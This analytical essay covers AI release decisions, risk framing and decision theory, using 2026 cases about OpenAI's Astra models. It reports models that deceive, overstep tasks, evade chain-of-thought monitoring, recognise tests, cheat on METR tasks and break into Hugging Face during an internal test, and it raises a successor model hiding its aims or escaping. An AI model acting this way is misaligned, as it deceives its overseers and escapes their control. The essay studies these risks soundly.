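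On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached that level, which means the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

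OpenAI nevertheless considered its safeguards sufficient for release. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the strongest cyber functions. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it would later extend them to more defenders and that it expected the general version to interfere with some legitimate work at first.

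Later that month, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it holds back models such as this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

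Jackson approved of the decision but thought a private company should not be the one to make it, much as Khlaaf and Myers West would. These explanations also come from the companies themselves, so they show which reasons the companies were willing to publish, but not how much weight each reason had or which options the companies rejected in private.

### Better than the last model

OpenAI's published case for Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026), makes seven points about the release, and five of them compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

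Astra's predecessor, Sol, had a poor record in security tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that Sol was involved, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, but that Astra was not. OpenAI then built a similar test with decoy targets. Sol tried to reach them in 56 percent of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

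Astra looks safe compared with Sol, much as the ordinary release looked safer to the local thinker when compared with a rushed one. The comparison is still informative, because Astra's better behaviour reduces the risk of accidents if it replaces Sol in people's work. But Astra is also much better at finding and exploiting security flaws, so a criminal who got past its safeguards could do more damage with it. A full account of the marginal risk would have to include both changes.

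Comparing each model only with the last can also hide a gradual decline. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading this monitoring in some tests, according to its system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Monitoring therefore became harder in some respects with two releases in a row, but comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra shows only the second change.

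GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Thezvi argues that similar scores may therefore mean that the alignment of OpenAI's models is getting worse, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would otherwise.

The sequence fits a rule of releasing any model that does about as well as its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than earlier models, and GPT-6.2 Astra did about the same as GPT-6. The sequence fits equally well with a fixed standard that only GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. To tell the two rules apart, we would need a case where they lead to different decisions, such as a model that meets the fixed standard but is less safe than an unusually safe predecessor.

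### The risks of waiting

In the original release example, withholding had a value of 0 in every outcome. However, *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that withholding an AI model carries serious risks if the company keeps using it internally.

The argument assumes that AI systems may do most of the work of building their successors. If a company uses a model that has bad aims, or that serves only a few people, to build a more powerful one, the successor may inherit those aims. By the time the company asks whether the successor is safe to release, the successor may be able to hide its intentions, influence the decision or escape. On this account, the dangerous decision is to use the original model for AI research, and a safety check before public release comes too late.

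A long delay before public release widens the gap between the models a company uses and those everyone else knows about. Governments and the public have less warning of what is coming, outside researchers have weaker models to study, and a small group has powerful tools that nobody else can use. The essay says that giving access only to selected partners loses most of the benefits of public release. It recommends delaying release only if the company also slows development and internal use.

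The essay's main example is Mythos, which Anthropic had used internally since 24 February but still had not released publicly four months later. The essay tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training it, because its capabilities did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

The most direct reply is that public release also gives the model to criminals. The essay accepts that delay probably reduces this danger in the short term. It describes a strategy of always keeping public models well behind private ones to give defenders a head start, but says this would be expensive and require discipline. It also accepts that public models help other companies catch up, which could speed up the race, and calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing them. Delaying release might also make it easier to slow development later.

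The Hugging Face break-in supports part of the argument, because OpenAI's agents caused it during an internal test and one of the models involved had never been released. Anthropic has acknowledged that keeping a system in-house does not eliminate its risks, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios. But the break-in is at least as good a reason to restrict internal use as to release models sooner.

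The two companies have sometimes slowed development as well as release. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the break-in and kept a large training run on hold until 28 August. Exame reports that by November Anthropic had postponed a stage of training to improve security, and that staff at both companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones. The essay's objection applies fully to keeping future models inside the laboratory, but hardly at all to halting training.

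### Salience among other explanations

OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's policy and Project Glasswing show that developers consider alternatives when deciding whether to release or withhold a model, but do not show that contrast between the options gave a catastrophe more or less weight than its probability warranted.

New information is an obvious competing explanation. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards. The company had learned that its agents could break into another firm without its noticing for about a week. A sensible manager would raise her estimate of the risk after that, even if the incident had received no publicity.

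The incident was also vivid and involved OpenAI's own systems. In November, OpenAI was still training its most advanced models without live internet access and said that its new requirements were slowing releases. But companies near a hurricane held extra cash for almost two years, so four months is too short to tell whether OpenAI was reacting to a vivid event or had learned something about the risk.

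Law may also have influenced the outcomes. The essay on delayed release says that the US government restricted GPT-5.6 and imposed export controls on another Anthropic model, Claude Fable. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices met new requirements in California and the European Union. A company legally required to assess catastrophic risks might withhold a model to avoid breaking the law, whatever its executives thought of the danger.

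Competition could have encouraged either release or withholding. Revenue and the fear of falling behind favour release, but a company may also hold a model back to avoid another public failure that would drive customers to a rival. OpenAI's posts on Astra do not mention any competitor's model or invoke the marginal-risk provision, but competition may have influenced the decision without being given as a reason.

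To isolate the effect of salience, we would need two decisions with the same probabilities and consequences that differed only in the contrast between options. No pair of these cases comes close. In two of the cases, the companies chose the middle option of restricted access, so those cases don't test the effect of a decoy either.

### "Cannot rule out" and "meets the threshold"

Companies also change how they describe a model as evidence comes in. OpenAI has used three kinds of wording for a model near a danger threshold.

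| Wording | What it expresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "We cannot rule out" the threshold | Uncertainty that remains after testing | Astra, 7 August 2026 |
| We "treated" the model as having reached it | A decision about safeguards | OpenAI's first model treated as High in cybersecurity, February 2026 |
| The model "meets" the threshold | A belief about what the model can do | Astra, 1 September 2026 |

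"Cannot rule out" is compatible with almost any probability. A person can truthfully say they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold whether they think the chance is 2 percent or 90 percent. At either probability, they might treat the model as having crossed it as a precaution. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company has done this "out of an abundance of caution" even without direct evidence that a model had crossed the threshold.

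The same document notes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of having a dangerous capability. A test gives a high score to 98 percent of models with the capability and 20 percent of those without it. After a low score, that chance falls to about 0.3 percent. After a high score, it rises only to 35 percent, because many models without the capability also score high. The evaluators then can't rule the capability out, even though the model probably lacks it.

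For Astra, the change from "cannot rule out" to "meets" reflected new evidence. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while attempting it. In expert-led tests, the model also broke out of a well-protected web browser and gained full control of an operating system.

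OpenAI's wording changed more than its precautions did. It had already tightened security, extended its monitoring and arranged outside tests when it could not rule out that the threshold had been reached. By the second announcement, the company had mostly become more certain about a danger it was already preparing for, but a reader who saw only the two announcements might think the danger had suddenly increased.

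None of the three phrases gives the probability of a catastrophe. A model can meet the Critical threshold and still be unlikely to cause one if its safeguards work and few people want to misuse it. The definition of severe harm also varies. In the Preparedness Framework, it means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the Frontier Governance Framework, which follows legal definitions, the risks include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could therefore conclude that the same model poses a catastrophic risk under one document but not the other.

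### Three successes in ten

Writers also choose how to present test results. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. A writer could accurately say that the model can carry out the attack, that it succeeded in 30 percent of attempts, or that it usually failed.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 7 to 65 percent. If an attacker could make five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 30 percent at the low end, 83 percent at the observed rate and over 99 percent at the high end. Even the low figure would worry the owner of a real network that resembled the simulation. The interval accounts only for chance in the ten attempts, not for differences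 between the simulation and a real network.

OpenAI's figures for Astra also look different over repeated attempts. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber *jailbreak* tests, in which people try to get around a model's restrictions, while Sol refused 59 percent. That means 8.5 percent of requests got past Astra's refusals, compared with 41 percent for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This shows why a refusal rate above 90 percent can sound more reassuring than it should, but it doesn't estimate how often criminals succeed, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has further layers of protection that might catch them.

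Reporting a risk as a ratio can leave out its absolute size. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but the overview does not give the number of flags. Sol could have received 1,000 and Astra 500, or Sol 2 and Astra 1, and the difference would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to release the model. The overview also omits the number of runs behind Astra's clean record with the decoy targets, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on the risk.

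### How to count cheating

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR published time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

An evaluator can count a cheating run as a failure, which gives the lowest horizon, count it as a success, which gives the highest, or leave it out. A customer who wants to know how much honest work the model can do should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model could achieve by any means would learn more from the highest figure, although METR did not consider the results robust.

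Cheating is itself a warning sign when a company is deciding whether to release a model. A model that breaks the rules to get a high score has behaved less safely than one that fails honestly, but the two look the same if evaluators count both as failures. A company that reports only the 11.3 hours would make its model look less capable and conceal the misbehaviour that lowered the number. Publishing all three values at least shows readers that the way METR counted cheating changed the result more than 20-fold.

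### Scenarios and insurers' estimates

These tests cover only what evaluators have thought to test. OpenAI's decoy targets, for example, came from an earlier incident. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the *Lucretius problem*, and proposes a way to estimate losses from AI disasters that have no precedent.

One team would write detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working separately, would estimate the probability of each and the losses it would cause. Decision-makers would then combine the estimates, and the teams would repeat the process as they learned more. American terrorism insurance provides a precedent. In 2024 the federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium in Atlanta, and it specified the street corner and wind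 direction.

In the simplest version of their model, disasters occur at random at a certain average rate, and each causes a random loss. If *N*(*t*) is the number of disasters up to time *t* and *Z*ᵢ is the loss from the *i*th, the total loss is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*).

The expected yearly loss is the average number of disasters per year multiplied by the average loss from each. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has had only one kind of incident, which happens every five years and costs $50 million, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. Scenario writers then describe an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, and underwriters give it a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000 and a cost of $100 billion. That adds $50 million a year, so an estimate based only on past incidents would leave out five-sixths of the total.

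The new figure is only as accurate as the underwriters' guess at the probability. At 1 in 200, the scenario would add $500 million a year, and at 1 in 20,000 it would add $5 million. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot remove this deep uncertainty. They argue that it would still help by bringing neglected risks to mind and by forcing people who fear an implausible disaster to quantify the risk.

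The experiments on presentation suggest two dangers. The first is that a vivid scenario could make a disaster seem more likely than it is, though each added detail, such as a street corner or a wind direction, can only make that exact event less likely. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to work independently of the writers, which might limit this effect. The second is that writers could describe the same disaster in several ways. If underwriters gave four overlapping versions of the grid attack a chance of 1 in 2,000 each, adding those chances would overstate the risk, much as splitting an outcome into several entries can increase its decision weight.

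A company deciding whether to release a model would also need two estimates for every scenario, one with the release and one without. Suppose the chance of the grid attack is 1 in 2,000 with the release. If the chance without it is 1 in 20,000, the release adds $45 million to the expected yearly loss. If a rival's model has already raised the chance to 1 in 2,100, the release adds only about $2.4 million.

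## Which effects are errors, and which remedies have been tested

A company may be right to withhold an AI model when no rival offers a similar one and to release it when a rival does, because the release has different consequences in each case. If the consequences and probabilities stay the same and only the way the options are presented changes, a different choice needs some other justification.

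### A test for context effects

To test its own decision, an organisation can make a table of each option's payoff in every state and the probability of each state. It can then change only the wording or the list of options and see whether its choice changes. If the new version requires changing a number in the original table, it is a different problem.

Comparing two groups of readers takes more people than most organisations have. With DeKay's complete descriptions, a gap of about 10 percentage points remained between wordings. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size, such as 25 percent versus 35 percent, an experimenter needs more than 300 readers in each group. A board could instead have each member decide from one version and, some weeks later, from the other. This will miss some effects because people may remember their first answer and repeat it.

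A changed choice still doesn't prove an error, because the reader may have learned something from the new list or the new wording.

### What a menu can tell people

Sen argues that a menu can affect a choice by bringing a norm into play, as with the last apple, or by providing information. In one of his examples, someone might accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but go home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The tea is no different, but the person has learned a good deal about the host from the added option.

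A board could reason in the same way about the rushed release that skips some testing. Even if board members never meant to choose that release, they may conclude that the organisation is careless about testing if a senior manager seriously proposes it. It would then be sensible for them to raise their estimate of the ordinary release's risk and withhold the system.

The local thinker of salience theory switches the opposite way, from withholding to the ordinary release, because the ordinary release's disaster stands out less beside the rushed plan's worse one. Sen's argument does little to justify this switch, since it is hard to see what the board could learn from the rushed plan that would show the ordinary release to be safer. If the plan is listed only because a template requires three options, it carries no information and neither change is justified.

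### What wording can tell people

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, make a similar argument about descriptions. They call two frames *information equivalent* if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which frame the speaker used. Logically equivalent frames can fail this condition. For example, a speaker may be more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it was full a moment ago, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that someone has drunk from it.

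Leong (2017) compares this account with two rival explanations of framing, using the example of ground beef described as lean. The word "lean" might have pleasant associations, or it might lead people to think of the beef's good points first and so to think of more of them. Neither process has anything to do with how good the beef is, so under either explanation the effect is a bias.

Suppose memo writers who think the system is safe write "999 releases in 1,000 go well" 80 percent of the time, and worried writers write it 30 percent of the time. A reader who thought the two kinds of writer equally likely should now be 73 percent confident that this writer thinks the system is safe. But she has learned about the writer's opinion, which may reflect the writer's interests. If she already accepts the figure of 0.001, the wording is no reason to change it.

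In most framing experiments, experimenters assign the wording at random, but participants don't know that. They may reasonably but wrongly infer something from the choice of wording. If an experimenter told everyone that a coin toss had picked the wording, information leakage could not explain any effect that remained. An organisation can remove the leak with a fixed template that states good and bad outcomes in the same order every time and puts the writer's recommendation on a separate line.

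The philosopher Sarah Fisher offers a broader defence. She argues that many apparent framing effects may not violate invariance, partly because people do not always recognise two descriptions as equivalent. This excuses the person choosing more than it justifies her choice. If she would choose differently under each description, at least one of those choices is not the one she would make if she saw that the descriptions were equivalent.

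Bermúdez (2022), in *Rational framing effects*, argues that frames can also help people reflect by drawing their attention to particular considerations. A manager can truthfully describe withholding a system as protecting the public or as leaving customers with a rival's worse system, and each description identifies a real reason. Once she has both in mind, though, she has to weigh them together. This defence does not support letting her decision depend on which description she happened to read.

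### Fear, fairness and death counts

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) describes people who focus on how bad an outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is. In one experiment on arsenic in drinking water, a tenfold difference in a vividly described cancer risk did not change how much people would pay to remove it. Sunstein treats this as a mistake. In *The Laws of Fear*, a review of the psychologist Paul Slovic's work, Sunstein (2001) had already concluded that sensible law will follow statistical evidence and not ordinary people's judgments.

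Slovic is more sympathetic to those judgments. He thinks people often care about features of a risk that a death count leaves out, such as whether the people exposed chose it, whether it is distributed fairly, and whether it could kill many people at once.

Such features can justify treating a disaster as worse than its death toll suggests, but not ignoring its probability. Someone who counts a loss of 8,000 lives as 16,000 should still find a 1 in 1,000 chance of it far worse than a 1 in 1 million chance. Rewording the memo does not change these features, so they give no reason for the choice to change. They also count against every option that has them. If the public never agreed to bear the risk of the organisation's system, it probably never agreed to bear the risk of the rival's either.

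Sunstein concedes that fear is itself a harm, so it can matter even when it is excessive. In the release example, where releasing is worth 1.99, public fear that did 3 units of harm would make withholding the better choice, even if everyone who was afraid had the probability wrong. If a clear explanation reduced that harm to 1, releasing would be better again.

### Extra weight as protection against wrong estimates

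A more practical defence is that estimates of rare disasters may be wrong, as the physicists' critics argued about colliders. If there is a 10 percent chance that the estimate of 0.001 is ten times too low, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019, and releasing is worth −5.2. A 10 percent chance that the estimate is ten times too high would reduce the probability only to 0.00091. The two errors do not cancel, because an underestimate leaves out much more risk than an overestimate adds.

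A manager who nearly doubles the weight of a remote disaster could be rational if the extra weight allows for error in the estimate. This reasoning supports an allowance that depends on how reliable the estimate is, not one that grows when the disaster is vivid or when a table lists it twice. If the engineers have already included the possibility of error in their figure, adding it again counts it twice.

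The dangers of withholding should be adjusted in the same way whenever they also rest on an uncertain estimate. If the rival's system has an estimated 0.0005 chance of disaster, and the same 10 percent chance that the estimate is ten times too low, the adjusted probability is 0.00095. The organisation will usually know less about the rival's system than about its own, so the chance of such an underestimate may be higher. If it is 20 percent, the adjusted probability is 0.0014, and the allowance for withholding should be larger than the allowance for releasing. If withholding leaves everyone safe, there is no such danger to adjust, and the defence favours only caution.

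### Judging options side by side

Some remedies for distorted judgment have been tested in experiments with officials. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, surveyed 191 US federal employees whose work involved evidence about government programmes. Each person read descriptions of six hypothetical programmes and gave the highest cost at which they would fund each one. The descriptions included how many people a programme reached, what outcome it changed and how long the effect lasted. Toma and Bell combined these into a single measure of impact.

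Toma and Bell then estimated an *elasticity*, the percentage by which a valuation rises when impact rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 1, a programme with ten times the impact would be valued ten times as highly. One remedy showed two versions of the same programme on one screen. The other, an "impact calculator", converted each possible cost into a yearly cost per person helped, using only numbers the officials already had. Toma and Bell also tested 500 members of the public, and the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* gives the separate effects of the two remedies for this group. The table shows what each elasticity implies for a tenfold difference in impact.

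| Display | Elasticity, officials | Value of ten times the impact, officials | Elasticity, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| One programme at a time | 0.33 | 2.1 times as much | 0.21 |
| Two versions side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times as much | 0.46 |
| Impact calculator | 0.53 | 3.4 times as much | 0.38 |

An official may have good reasons, such as a limited budget, to value a programme with twice the impact less than twice as much. But neither remedy changed a programme's impact, so the officials' original answers cannot have reflected only what they wanted. Using both remedies together roughly doubled the effect, though Toma and Bell tested the combination only on the public.

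The side-by-side display was tested on an easy case, because the two versions differed only in their impact. Officials may also have inferred from seeing them together which number the researchers thought important, a form of information leakage. None of the programmes involved a rare disaster, the officials had no real money at stake, and only 13 percent of those invited completed the survey.

Comparison can also mislead, because people often compare options when they choose but then live with only one (Hsee and Zhang, 2004, *Distinction Bias*). A difference that looks large when the options are side by side may hardly matter afterwards. The evidence for this is mixed. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Anvari and colleagues in 2021. In its first study, people who saw the scenarios side by side exaggerated how much happier they would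 be if they sold 240 copies of a book rather than 160, but they did not exaggerate differences in kind.

A board that sees a 1 in 1,000 risk beside a 1 in 1,100 risk could likewise treat a small improvement as decisive. It can guard against this by also asking whether it would accept each option alone. It should leave out plans it has already rejected, such as the rushed release, since they add only a contrast to the comparison.

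### Tables that line up outcomes

To test whether a display improves decisions, researchers need a choice with a right answer. Tversky and Kahneman used two gambles that each had a 90 percent chance of paying nothing, a 6 percent chance of winning $45 and a 2 percent chance of losing $15. The gambles differed only in two other outcomes, each with a 1 percent chance. The better gamble paid $45 instead of $30 in one, and lost $10 instead of $15 in the other. All 88 participants chose the better gamble.

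The experimenters then merged entries with the same payoff. In the shorter table, the worse gamble's 1 percent chance of winning $30 appeared opposite the better gamble's 1 percent chance of losing $10, and 58 percent of people chose the worse gamble.

In *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty*, Leland, Schneider and Wilcox turned this observation into a general method. Their aligned tables set apart what the two gambles share, order the other payoffs from best to worst, and give both payoffs in a column the same probability. They tested the method on 137 people. In three problems where one gamble was plainly worse, people chose the worse one 57 to 81 percent of the time from compact tables, but 2 or 3 percent of the time from aligned ones.

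The results were more mixed when neither gamble was plainly better. Aligned tables got rid of the usual Allais pattern, but in three of four sets of problems people switched significantly more often in the opposite direction. Leland and colleagues knew of no theory that predicted this. People also chose the riskier gamble about 31 percentage points less often from aligned tables, and we can't tell from the experiment whether that extra caution was an improvement. Aligned tables usually have more entries than compact ones, so event splitting may account for some of the change.

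Leland and colleagues' method has another drawback for decisions about disasters, because it lines payoffs up by rank, not by the state in which they occur. In the example with a rival's system, it would put half of the organisation's own 0.001 chance of disaster opposite the rival's 0.0005 chance, as though both options led to the same disaster. A reader would see that releasing adds a 0.0005 chance of losing 8,000, but not that it prevents one disaster and causes another, which may affect different people.

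Tables arranged by state show this, but the evidence that they improve choices is mixed. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, made the usual Allais choices. He then redrew the problem as a table of lottery tickets, changed one of his answers, and felt he had corrected an error. According to Leland and colleagues, Moskowitz found in a 1974 experiment that people were no more consistent with tables than with written descriptions, but four later studies found that clearer displays reduced the Allais pattern.

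### Formats, added risk and thresholds

The evidence for giving a risk in several formats is mostly indirect. DeKay's complete descriptions reduced the effect of wording, and the fuller comparisons that Kunreuther and colleagues tried helped people tell very small risks apart, but both findings come from studies of lay people. The experiments on percentages and frequencies compared readers who saw one format with readers who saw the other, so they do not show how people respond when they see both.

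The argument for stating the total risk alongside the added risk rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. Readers need the total to judge whether the risk is tolerable, and they need the amount a release adds, such as 0.01 percentage points, to judge whether withholding it would reduce that total.

Arithmetic also supports fixing thresholds before results arrive. Suppose a system fails 1 percent of safety tests, and an organisation plans to run 300 tests and release the system if it fails no more than one. The system has about a 20 percent chance of passing. If managers see three failures and then decide that three is acceptable, they are using a standard that the same system would meet about 65 percent of the time. Managers can still waive a written threshold, as Mulloy repeatedly did with NASA's launch restriction. A useful rule therefore also specifies who may change it and on what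 evidence.

### A one-page summary of the release decision

The summary below applies these remedies to the example in which withholding leaves a rival's system in use. It lists both options side by side, arranges their payoffs by state, and gives good and bad outcomes in two formats.

| | Releasing | Withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Neither system would fail (probability 0.9985) | 6 | 0 |
| Own system would fail (0.001) | −8,000 | 0 |
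| Rival's system would fail (0.0005) | 6 | −8,000 |
| Chance of no disaster | 99.90% (9,990 in 10,000) | 99.95% (9,995 in 10,000) |
| Chance of a disaster | 0.10% (10 in 10,000) | 0.05% (5 in 10,000) |
| Expected value | −2.0 | −4.0 |

The second half of the page shows how the answer depends on the estimates and the baseline. Each row gives the number of disasters expected in 10,000 decisions like this one.

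| Assumption | Disasters if released | Disasters if withheld | Added by releasing | Advantage of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineers' estimates are right | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Each estimate has a 10% chance of being ten times too low | 19 | 9.5 | 9.5 | −1.6 |
| The same, but with a 20% chance for the rival's system | 19 | 14 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Own estimate as in the second row, and the rival withdraws its system anyway | 19 | 0 | 19 | −9.2 |

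The ordinary benefit of 6 offsets about 7.5 added disasters in 10,000, because 6 divided by 8,000 is 0.00075. The organisation can therefore write its rule before testing begins: release the system if it adds fewer than 7.5 disasters per 10,000, using the allowance for error in the second row. Here the system adds 9.5, so the organisation should withhold it.

The third row would reverse that recommendation, and it differs from the second only in how far the organisation trusts its estimate for the rival's system. The organisation should check that estimate of 1 in 2,000, and find out whether the rival intends to keep its system in use, before arguing further about the 1 in 1,000 for its own. It should use the third row's allowance only if it has evidence for it that is independent of its wish to release.
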